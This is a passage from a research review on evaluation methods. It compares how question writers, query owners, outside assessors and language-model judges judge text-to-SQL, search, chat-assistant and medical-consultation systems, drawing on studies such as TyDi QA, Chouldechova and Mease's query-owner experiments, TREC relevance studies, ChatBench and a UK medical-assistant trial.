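However, the 13 points overstate the effect of seeing the source. SQuAD's questions come from only 536 articles, which puts a learned search at a disadvantage on articles it hasn't trained on. On the development questions, keyword search led by just 1.6 points. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) reports a similar pattern: another learned search beat keyword search on every collection except SQuAD. The paper suggests the same two explanations, shared wording and the small number of articles, but doesn't separate their effects.

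In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) measured shared wording more directly. Their question writers saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that those characters didn't answer. The researchers then counted the words, excluding very common ones, that each question shared with the text around its answer. The English questions shared 0.38 words on average, compared with 0.91 and 1.52 in two collections whose writers had seen the answers.

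Telling people to use their own words doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from reusing a passage's wording. The instructions for *SelQA* (2016) encouraged this, but its designers still expected overlap, so they had workers rephrase the questions with different terms. Overlap makes questions easier. In *Beat the AI* (2020), SQuAD questions shared a run of three words with their passage on average, and questions with less overlap were harder for all three models in the study.

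Database questions also vary in how often they name the columns a query needs. Deng and colleagues found that 39.2% of the Spider questions they examined named every column that the gold query compares with a value. In eight other collections, the share ranged from zero to 11.4%. In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that a system with 69.0% accuracy on Spider scored between 0.5% and 41.6% on those other collections.

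Column names are only part of the reason, because some of the other collections need kinds of query that Spider doesn't contain. Spider-Realistic keeps Spider's queries and changes only the questions, so it is a better test of wording. RAT-SQL's drop from 69.8% to 52.4% still overstates the effect of rewording, because Deng and colleagues chose a harder set of questions before rewording them. They don't report how the parser did on the same 508 questions in their original wording, which would have shown the effect of rewording alone.

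### Would a few rows be enough?

Yao and colleagues suggest that evaluators who write their own questions should see "just a few rows" of the table, as the workers who paraphrased WikiSQL's questions did. This would stop them from looking up most answers but still give them an idea of what each column holds, which the column names alone may not.

For WikiSQL, Zhong and colleagues showed workers the first four rows of a table, but the value in the machine-made question could come from any row. A worker might have had to paraphrase a question about Kanjiža without seeing the row that contained it. Evaluators who write their own questions avoid this problem, because they can only ask about what they have seen or already know.

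Evaluators who see only a few rows can still borrow the column names. An evaluator who sees a column called "Crates" will probably ask about crates, while someone at the depot might say "boxes" or ask how much went out. Because a text-to-SQL system has to match the question to the column names, borrowing them would make the test too easy even if evaluators understood their own questions perfectly.

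Even a short prompt influences how people word questions. Clark and colleagues checked 100 of their questions and found that each shared one or two words with the 100 characters its writer had seen. This did little harm, because the system didn't have to find the answer in those 100 characters. With a database, however, the evaluator borrows words from the same schema that the system uses.

Two collections of questions about stories, NarrativeQA and DuoRC, offer a possible solution. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) explains that the people who wrote the questions worked from one text, and the system had to read another text about the same events. Researchers could do something similar by describing the database in ordinary language, for example as a record of what the company sent to its customers each month and from where. Evaluators would write their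 questions from this description. They would see the column names only afterwards, and only if real users would see them.

People who know less about the data ask less precise questions. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", which could be about plants or chemistry. This ambiguity becomes a problem only if researchers later give the question to someone else, who then has to answer the system's prompts. Some questions will also have no answer in the database. For about half of the English questions in TyDi QA, the article that Clark and colleagues paired with the question contained no passage that answered it. Researchers would have to decide whether to discard such questions or give the system credit for recognising that they have no answer.

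### Separating help with intent from help with the answer

It is fairly well documented that seeing a source affects how people word questions, although the collections differ in too many ways to show exactly how large the effect is. The idea that seeing too much of the data during the test itself also has an effect is so far only an argument. To measure that effect, researchers would have to vary what evaluators know about the intent separately from what they know about the data.

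Researchers could start with questions whose intent they already know and write a short, plain-language note explaining each one. For the deliveries question, the note might be "Alloa is one of the places we send goods from, and I want to know how many crates left there." The note should not include SQL or describe how the database stores months. Researchers would then randomly assign evaluators to four groups, all of which see the question and the column names. One group would get nothing more, one would get the note, one the records, and one both.

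These accuracies are invented to show how to read the results:

| | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| With the note | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Giving evaluators only the note raises accuracy by five points, which is the benefit of understanding the intent. Giving them only the records raises it by six, but some of that gain comes from using the records to work out what the question means. For evaluators who already have the note, the records add only three points. This is the estimated effect of overexposure, assuming the note fully explains the intent and real users know nothing about the records.

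Real users often know something about the data, so researchers should ask them what they know. A short quiz for a sample of the people who will use the system could ask what Alloa is and how the database writes months. If nearly everyone at the company knows that Alloa is a depot but nobody knows the month format, evaluators should be given only the fact about Alloa. Researchers could do this by showing them the row for Alloa's April delivery with the month column covered. Evaluators would learn that Alloa is a depot but couldn't work out the March total.

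The study would have to be much larger than the MISP-SQL experiments, which had 300 sessions per condition. Distinguishing 0.89 from 0.92 takes about 1,500 sessions per group (80% power at the 5% level). Giving all four groups the same questions and comparing them question by question could reduce that number. Researchers could also choose more questions with unfamiliar names, vague wording or oddly stored values, where the differences should be largest, but the result would overstate the effect on an ordinary set of questions.

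## Askers compared with outsiders as judges

Evaluators who get a note about a question's intent still learn it second-hand. Researchers can see more of what outsiders miss by having both the asker and outsiders judge the same results. Web search suits this comparison because queries are so short. Someone who types "Tyler Perry" may want his films, his biography or tickets to a show, and only that person knows which.

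### Search queries and their owners

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their own Google histories and submit queries they had made for personal reasons. Each assessor could submit one query at each of seven points over 19 weeks, and they submitted 23,530 in total. The assessor who submitted a query was its owner.

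Over the next seven weeks, the researchers ran six experiments on subsets of these queries. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors picked at random from the same pool. Each assessor saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. The screen did not show whether the query was their own. Some assessors never replied, so the analysis covers the 39% to 55% of queries that the owner and at least one outsider had judged.

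In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease deliberately made one list worse by rearranging Google's own ranking, which they assumed was better on average. An owner may have good reason to prefer the rearranged list for a particular query, but over thousands of queries, the group that favours Google's ranking more strongly is presumably judging more accurately. This let them compare the groups' accuracy without relying on anyone's account of what a query meant.

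Assessors scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference, and −1 for choosing the worse list. Owners scored higher on average than outsiders in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.049, while the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. Chouldechova and Mease calculated how many assessors of each kind it would take to detect that one list was better.

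| How the worse list differed | Significant owner advantage | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 in place of 12–20, below the same top result | Yes | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | Yes | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | No | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Result 21 inserted into a list made of results 1 and 12–20 | No | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
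| Results for the query without its third word | Yes | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The numbers come from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which excludes zero when

number of assessors > (1.96 × standard deviation of scores / average score)².

A study of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, researchers would need roughly twice as many assessors of either kind, but the percentage savings would stay the same. Since the number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, savings of 41% and 44% suggest that outsiders' choices carried about three quarters as much signal as owners'.

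Owners did better than outsiders in different ways, depending on how the worse list was made. When it came from a shortened query, owners picked it less often than outsiders did. For example, the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost the word "Mastercard". The shortened version probably brings up plausible pages about the same card, and an outsider could easily prefer them. When the worse list came from results 42–50, owners chose it about as often as outsiders did but were less often undecided.

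Owners may also have preferred some lists because they recognised them. In three experiments, the better list was Google's actual top ten, which owners had probably seen before. To rule this out, Chouldechova and Mease compared results 12–20 with results 42–50, using lists that both differed from the original everywhere except the top result. Owners still did significantly better, but their saving was only about half as large as the biggest savings, so memory may have contributed to those. However, owners could also choose a familiar list in the experiment that moved results 11 and 12 up, and they had no measurable advantage there.

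The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew which list was better. Earlier human assessments of the change had been fairly negative, but measurements of how real users responded in live traffic had been much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, which matched the live measurements. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal the change or publish the traffic data, and they admit that readers have little reason to be convinced.

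If their account is right, hiring more outsiders would not have solved the problem. Random misreadings weaken a preference, but they don't make outsiders dislike results that the askers don't dislike. Something about the changed results must have looked worse to people who didn't know what the asker wanted.

### Stable rankings of search systems

Earlier research on search reached a more reassuring conclusion. Much of it uses test collections from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A test collection contains documents, topics to search for, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. NIST usually has the same person write a topic and judge the documents for it. *Mix and Match* (2018) explains that the person who needs the information knows best what they are looking for, and that a written description of that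 need is never complete.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared topic authors' relevance judgments with those of other assessors. For the 50 topics in one collection, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents that the topic's author had judged. Pairs of assessors agreed on only about 40% of the documents that at least one of the pair considered relevant.

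Voorhees then rescored the search systems using many different combinations of these judgments, and the systems' order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Her rankings had a τ of about 0.89, which means that about one pair of systems in 18 changed places.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a modern collection of 43 queries from Bing's logs. Eight academics who study search judged documents on a four-point scale, with two judging each query. They agreed poorly with the original judgments and somewhat better with each other, yet τ was still between 0.88 and 0.90.

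These results conflict less with the query-owner experiments than they seem to. Outsiders also preferred the better list, on average, in all five experiments where Chouldechova and Mease knew which list was better. With enough assessors, either group would have ranked the two lists correctly, but owners needed fewer people.

Voorhees's outsiders also knew much more about the asker's intent than Chouldechova and Mease's, who saw only the query. Her topics averaged about 20 words of description and another 65 on what should count as relevant. The collection that Parry and colleagues used has no such descriptions, which ought to make it a harder test. But its original judges hadn't issued the Bing queries either, so the study compares outsiders with other outsiders and can't show whether the people who typed the queries would have ranked the systems the same way.

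### Why scores move more than rankings

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that a system's score often changes quite a bit depending on whose judgments researchers use. The new judgments that Parry and colleagues collected lowered most systems' scores. A strict assessor judges fewer of every system's documents relevant, so most of the drop in scores cancels out when researchers compare two systems.

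What remains is the part of the disagreement that affects one system more than the other. Suppose that, on topic *t*, an outsider's judgments change system A's lead over system B by an amount *e*ₜ. Over *T* topics,

measured lead = true lead + average of *e*ₜ.

If these errors are independent and favour neither system, their average over T topics has a standard deviation of σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation for a single topic. With invented values of σ = 0.10 and T = 50, that is about 0.014. A true lead of 0.05 would then almost never reverse, while a lead of 0.01 would reverse about a quarter of the time. Assessors can therefore disagree about many documents and still produce a stable ranking.

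A high τ gives little assurance about the order of two good systems. A field of 50 systems contains 1,225 pairs, so a τ of 0.88 means that about 74 pairs switch order. Most of these are likely to be close neighbours in the ranking, and those are the pairs a developer needs to compare when deciding whether a small change was worth making. Many of the other pairs combine a strong system with a weak one, which almost any assessor could put in order.

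Adding more topics won't help if the errors consistently favour one system. In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) compared generalist assessors with experts on queries about programming and biomedicine. The generalists disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than the experts did. The generalists also often seemed to give up and judge pages by surface features, such as whether the words of the query appeared. Judging this way rewards a system that matches words literally and penalises one that finds a better page with different wording, so it could favour the same system on every topic where it happens.

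Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges had created the topics and were experts in the search task, "silver" judges were experts but hadn't created the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic creators. The groups agreed poorly on individual documents, and their judgments produced small but consistent differences in systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be an acceptable substitute if researchers are careful when comparing systems, but that gold judges are preferable.

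In the study by Parry and colleagues, the systems that moved most in the ranking under the new judgments were those built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Some versions that used GPT-4o to reorder results fell significantly. Misread intent is only one possible reason. Developers have used this collection for years, so newer systems may have become fitted to how the original judges read the queries. Parry and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o was too sensitive to the order in which it received the results.

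Two assessors read the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" very differently. One imagined someone who wanted to know how dysarthria, a speech disorder, would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the link between the two conditions, and so rejected nearly every document. A system that gives families a gentle introduction would do well with the first assessor and badly with the second. Both readings are reasonable, and the query alone doesn't show which one the asker meant.

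Parry and colleagues tried to find out how much a fixed description of the intent would help. They wrote two descriptions for each of three queries and gave one to half the assessors and the other to the rest. Agreement was much better on the middle query than on the hardest one, but this compares different queries. Measuring the benefit of a description would require comparing agreement on the same query with and without it.

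Differences in interpretation also limit how high a score can usefully go. When Parry and colleagues treated the new assessors' average grades as a search system's ranking, it scored 0.81 out of 1 against the original judgments. The best systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher would agree with the original judge more closely than other careful people do, and it might be no more useful to anyone else.

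### Reading someone else's conversation

Someone judging a search result can compare a page with a query, but someone judging a chat assistant's conversation often has to estimate how satisfied the user was from the transcript alone.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested how well outsiders agree on such judgments. The study had 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers rated each conversation on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a film. After quality checks, each conversation had about five ratings.

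Müller and colleagues estimated reliability as the share of variation in ratings that came from real differences between conversations. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise, so they report reliability for one rater and for an average of about five. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Quality rated | One rater | Average of about five |
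|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Explanation of the recommendations | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

If one rater has reliability *R*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75, which Müller and colleagues treat as good, takes seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

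A simpler calculation in the same study gives a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to some raters being stricter than others. This explanation is hard to accept because the table's single-rater figures already count differences in strictness as error. A separate measure of agreement gives values close to the table's, so the zeros may come from a problem with the fitted model.

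The ratings of different qualities also tended to rise and fall together. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were almost interchangeable, and ratings of accuracy, usefulness and transparency were closely correlated with one another. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which the rater forms one general impression and applies it to every question. Asking outsiders separately whether a conversation was useful to the seeker may therefore add little to asking whether it was good. People who took part in the conversations might show a halo effect too, but the study didn't compare outsiders' ratings with theirs.

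Reliable ratings can also be wrong about the user. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied an Alexa assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. The users came to it on their own, and more than 5,000 rated their conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers sampled 100 of these conversations, 20 at each rating, and had three outsiders rate the transcripts from the user's perspective.

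The outsiders' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. With the ratings reduced to positive (3 to 5) or negative (1 or 2), outsiders agreed with each other 80% of the time and with users 61% of the time. By design, 60 of the 100 users had given a positive rating, so calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues think that the outsiders applied stricter standards. They compare the outsiders' average of 2.7 with a user average of 3.4, but the outsiders read a sample with 20 conversations at each user rating level, which has a user average of 3.0. The outsiders were only 0.3 points stricter on the conversations they read. Strictness is also a poor explanation for a low correlation, because marking every conversation down by the same amount doesn't change their order.

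Careless rating by users can't fully explain the low correlation either. If outsiders and users were judging the same thing, and noise were the only reason for the low correlation, a user's rating would need a reliability of about 0.24² / 0.70, or 0.08. Users who rated the same conversation twice would then hardly agree with themselves. More likely, they were responding to something the transcript didn't show, such as whether the recipe was the one they had wanted.

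### Whose experience was it?

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, compared users' ratings with outsiders'. Crowd workers talked with a language model about either an emotional experience of their own or a randomly assigned topic, such as the piano, and then rated the conversation. Three outsiders rated 96 of the 314 transcripts as if they were the users.

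Outsiders' ratings of how much they liked a conversation correlated with users' ratings at 0.14 when the conversation was about personal experiences and 0.35 when the topic was assigned. This difference is consistent with outsiders doing worse when the user has more private knowledge, but with only about 50 conversations of each kind, it could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.29). The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, so part of their disagreement with users is noise.

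Outsiders did no better when asked how closely the model's style resembled the user's, which a reader might be expected to judge as well as anyone. Their ratings had a correlation with users' ratings of −0.28 for personal experiences and 0.01 for assigned topics. In a conversation about taxes, the user began quite formally, while the model said things like "Ah" and "huh". The user gradually became more casual. Outsiders gave the match in style an average of 4.33 out of 5, but the user gave it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user felt forced to adapt, while the outsiders noticed only that the two styles had converged.

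That user and those outsiders experienced the same conversation differently, though they hadn't misunderstood each other's words. Explaining the user's original intent might not have brought their ratings closer.

### Model judges and researchers with their own questions

Many developers now use language models instead of human outsiders as judges. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for their personalised research assistant, MyScholarQA. The system reads papers that a researcher chooses and writes a profile of the researcher's interests. When the researcher asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on a particular method, and then writes a report with citations.

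The system did well in tests with simulated researchers and model judges. Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists, who each brought five papers and three questions of their own. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of problem that the earlier tests had missed. Of the suggestions they disliked, 43.8% would have narrowed the report too much and 23.6% strayed from what the researcher was trying to find out. Some complaints were more about taste. For about a quarter of the report parts they disliked, participants wanted another style or format, such as bullet points.

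Balepur and colleagues next tested whether model judges could catch these problems when told what to look for. They gave four language models the material that participants had seen, along with a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the participant had liked an output. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

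This is a demanding standard. One of the two liked outputs was the closest in style to the disliked one, and a judge can have some useful information about users' reactions and still not beat a guess that is right two thirds of the time. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or special training might help, and newer models may also do better. They didn't give the same task to human outsiders, so the result doesn't show that models judge worse than other people would.

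Part of the difficulty is that users often don't reveal their reactions. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. They tested whether models could identify those responses from what the user wrote next. On their measure, random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect judge scores 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%, and only 19.9% when it was also given the response itself. Small models trained on the data reached about 33%. A stronger model might pick up more clues, but it can't detect dissatisfaction that doesn't show in the text.

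Developers often check model judges against human raters, and the result depends on which humans they choose. In the study by Numaya and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings of style agreed better with outsiders' ratings than with users'. *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that a system's predicted product ratings were closer to those of third parties than to those of the people it had interviewed. A model and a human outsider both work from the text alone, so they can agree while both are wrong about what the user wanted.

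### Intent and the other advantages of asking

Askers differ from outsiders in more than knowing what they meant by the question. Someone who searches for a drug interaction may be a pharmacist, who could judge the results well even if a stranger had typed the query. Askers may also remember results they have already seen, and they have personal preferences that outsiders don't share. Any of these differences could make their judgments differ from an outsider's.

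The studies differ in which of these explanations they leave open.

| Comparison | Could expertise explain the gap? | Could memory? | Could taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and Mease: owners and outsiders, results 12–20 against 42–50 | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Bailey and colleagues: topic creators and other experts | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| Voorhees: topic authors and other assessors | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
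| Ferreira and colleagues: users and readers of transcripts | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Numaya and colleagues: users and readers of transcripts | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |

Differences in taste probably don't explain the query-owner results, because Chouldechova and Mease scored everyone against a list that was better on average. Owners with unusual preferences would sometimes choose the other list, which would lower the owners' score. Studies that measure only agreement are more open to this explanation, because differences in taste lower agreement too.

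The same people also served as owners of some queries and outsiders for others, so general skill and diligence can't account for much of the difference, though knowledge of the subject still could. Bailey and colleagues' comparison of gold and silver judges helps more here because both groups were experts in the task. According to Chouldechova and Mease, the gold judges agreed more with the silver judges than with the bronze, so part of what outsiders lack seems to be expertise. But gold and silver judges still agreed poorly, so differences in intent or taste may also matter.

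Expertise may also help people settle on what a query means. Chouldechova and Mease describe a 2011 study by Law, Bennett and Horvitz, who let some assessors choose queries from a list and assigned the same queries to others at random. Those who chose reported knowing more about the subjects and were less likely to change their interpretation of a query after judging the pages. None of the assessors had issued the queries, though, so a steady interpretation could still have been wrong.

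As with database questions, researchers could isolate the effect of knowing the intent by giving some outsiders a note that explains it and comparing them with outsiders of similar expertise who don't get the note. Here the owner could write the note when submitting the query. Any remaining gap between owners and the outsiders with the note would reflect the owners' other advantages, or details of the intent that the note left out.

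Owners should also judge some lists twice, a few weeks apart, to show how consistent they are with themselves. That consistency is a fairer standard for outsiders than perfect agreement. In Chouldechova and Mease's experiments, months could pass between a search and the judgment, and some owners may have forgotten why they searched or not recognised the query. If so, their judgments would look more like those of outsiders, and the experiments would understate the value of knowing the intent.

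## Chat assistants tested with assigned questions, with and without context

The people who tested MISP-SQL, a text-to-SQL system, mostly answered yes or no, but someone testing a chat assistant has to put the question into their own words, decide what to mention and make sense of a long reply. Researchers have tested assistants with exam questions, which contain everything needed to answer them, and with written medical cases, which evaluators act out. They have also asked people to rate replies to vague questions, and have tried to make those ratings more consistent by inventing details about the asker.

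### Exam questions turned into conversations

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that developers often use to compare language models. Normally a program sends the model the whole question and its four options, with no user involved. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer MMLU questions with a model's help. The study used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Another team had already checked these for errors, and Chang and colleagues rechecked the ones a strong reasoning model got wrong. Wrong gold answers, a major problem in text-to-SQL tests, should therefore matter little here.

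The main study had 650 crowd workers in the United States. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers could use the chatbot straight away, while others had to try each question alone first. All workers earned $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer. They could talk to the chatbot however they liked but couldn't copy and paste the question.

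To measure the models alone, the researchers sent each one the full question and options 50 times. The table compares these results with those of workers who could use the chatbot straight away.

| Subject | Model | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
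| Physics | GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| High-school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| College mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o helped people a lot, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in most subjects and much better on the moral scenarios, where they could overrule its mistakes. As a result, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9, and to 5 among workers who first tried each question without help. A developer who saw only the 25-point lead might pay for the larger model when the smaller one would serve users nearly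 as well.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a worker gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone got right all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the worker the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Often the worker had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

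In one question, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the worker must choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. If the worker leaves out the four options when asking the chatbot, the question has infinitely many right answers. The chatbot can explain that the number must lie between 450 and 549, but the worker then has to check the options against that range and pick 559.

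In 69% of the failed conversations with GPT-4o, the worker's first message wasn't a close rewording of the exam question. Chang and colleagues take this as further evidence that rewording caused the failures, but the figure means little without knowing how often successful conversations began the same way. Across the whole study, 34% of conversations began with a close rewording, got an answer and ended with the worker submitting it. Up to 66% of all conversations could therefore have begun with something else, which is close to the 69% for failed GPT-4o conversations. For failed Llama conversations, the figure was only 58%.

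These failures also differ from the misreadings in text-to-SQL tests, because here the workers didn't pass information on to the chatbot. A worker who left a number out of a mathematics problem had the number on the screen, and the question had no hidden intent. Misunderstanding may still have contributed, because someone who doesn't follow a problem can't tell which details matter.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tell people what to ask, and that people who wanted the answer for themselves might behave differently. They offered the bonus to make workers try harder, but in their pilot studies accuracy was only about three points higher with it, so a small payment is probably a poor substitute for wanting to know the answer.

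Banning copy and paste may have had a larger effect. The researchers wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head, who has nothing to paste. But a worker who has just read a mathematics problem doesn't know it as well as a question they thought of themselves, and a student stuck on the same problem at home could paste it in. The ban probably led workers to leave out more of the problem than that student would, and more than people leave out of their own questions.

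### Medical cases acted out by the public

In a medical consultation, the patient knows things that the assistant can only learn by being told. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well assistants perform in this situation by giving written cases to 1,298 UK adults. The participants acted out scripted symptoms, although the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results as evidence of risks to "real users seeking help with their own medical symptoms".

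Three doctors wrote ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each case also described the patient's life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

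The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. They got credit if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers, and most participants answered for two cases.

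| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models during conversations with participants | 65.7% to 73.2% | – |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used their own methods, mostly web searches, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used a model, though fewer than half of them named one. The two groups chose the best course of action about equally often. Newer models have since replaced the three models tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether they would help real users more.

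To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the 1,800 conversations with models. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant assigned a gallstones case didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Another apparently held back details on purpose to test the model's suggestions against them later.

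The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. One focused on a mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the case. Bean and colleagues highlighted two participants who sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the headache case, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

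Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o should have asked the other participant about this, since both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Someone whose headache had really struck in the middle of a film might have been less likely to leave out its sudden onset than someone who had only read about it.

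### How much of the medical gap comes from acting?

Participants with and without models acted out the same scripts for the same pay, and neither group had the symptoms, so acting doesn't explain why those who used models named fewer relevant conditions. It could still explain part of the 60-point gap between those participants and the models alone, if acting makes people describe a case badly or lose interest in the answer.

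About 26 of those points disappeared before or during the conversation, because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 69% of conversations on average. The other 34 or so disappeared between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Omitted details can therefore directly explain less than half of the loss. They may also have contributed to the later loss if they led the models to add wrong suggestions that made the right one harder to pick out.

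The scoring also makes the later loss look worse than it was. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants named 1.33, and one match was enough for full credit. If participants had copied 1.33 of the 2.21 conditions at random, a relevant one would have appeared in roughly 0.69 × 1.33 / 2.21 = 41% of answers. This estimate is crude because it treats every conversation as average and assumes at most one relevant condition in each, but it suggests that much of the drop from 69% to under 34.5% came from participants naming fewer conditions than the models did. Participants also weren't good at picking out the right suggestions, since 38.7% of the conditions they named were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models mentioned.

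It is also odd to ask someone pretending to be ill to name conditions. A patient at home needs to decide where to go for help and has no reason to list every diagnosis. The gap in choosing a course of action was about 12 points, which is probably closer to what matters in ordinary use.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a simulated patient, a copy of GPT-4o that received each case and talked to the same models. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patient couldn't get bored or distracted, but it still lost 34 of the 95 points, perhaps partly because the researchers told it to use plain language and keep its messages short. The participants' additional loss didn't necessarily come from inattention, since they did badly on different cases from the simulated patient. Chang and colleagues had a related problem with a simulated user for exam questions,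 which made too few mistakes until they trained it on real conversations.

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions people asked chatbots in everyday use, found that real users may also unintentionally omit context and get misleading replies as a result. The analysis doesn't compare them with people acting out a script, so we can't tell which group omits more.

Doctors deal with omissions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An assistant that doesn't ask about missing symptoms has a real weakness, even if the test makes omissions more frequent.

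Acting as a patient may even make the task easier. Before chat assistants became common, researchers often tested symptom checkers (apps that ask about symptoms and suggest what to do) by having someone enter written cases. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* warns that such tests may overestimate accuracy, because patients describe their complaints less clearly than people working from a script. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* adds that the written cases are often unusually clear. The doctors in Bean and colleagues' study revised their cases until they all agreed on the right course of action, and few patients describe their symptoms that clearly.

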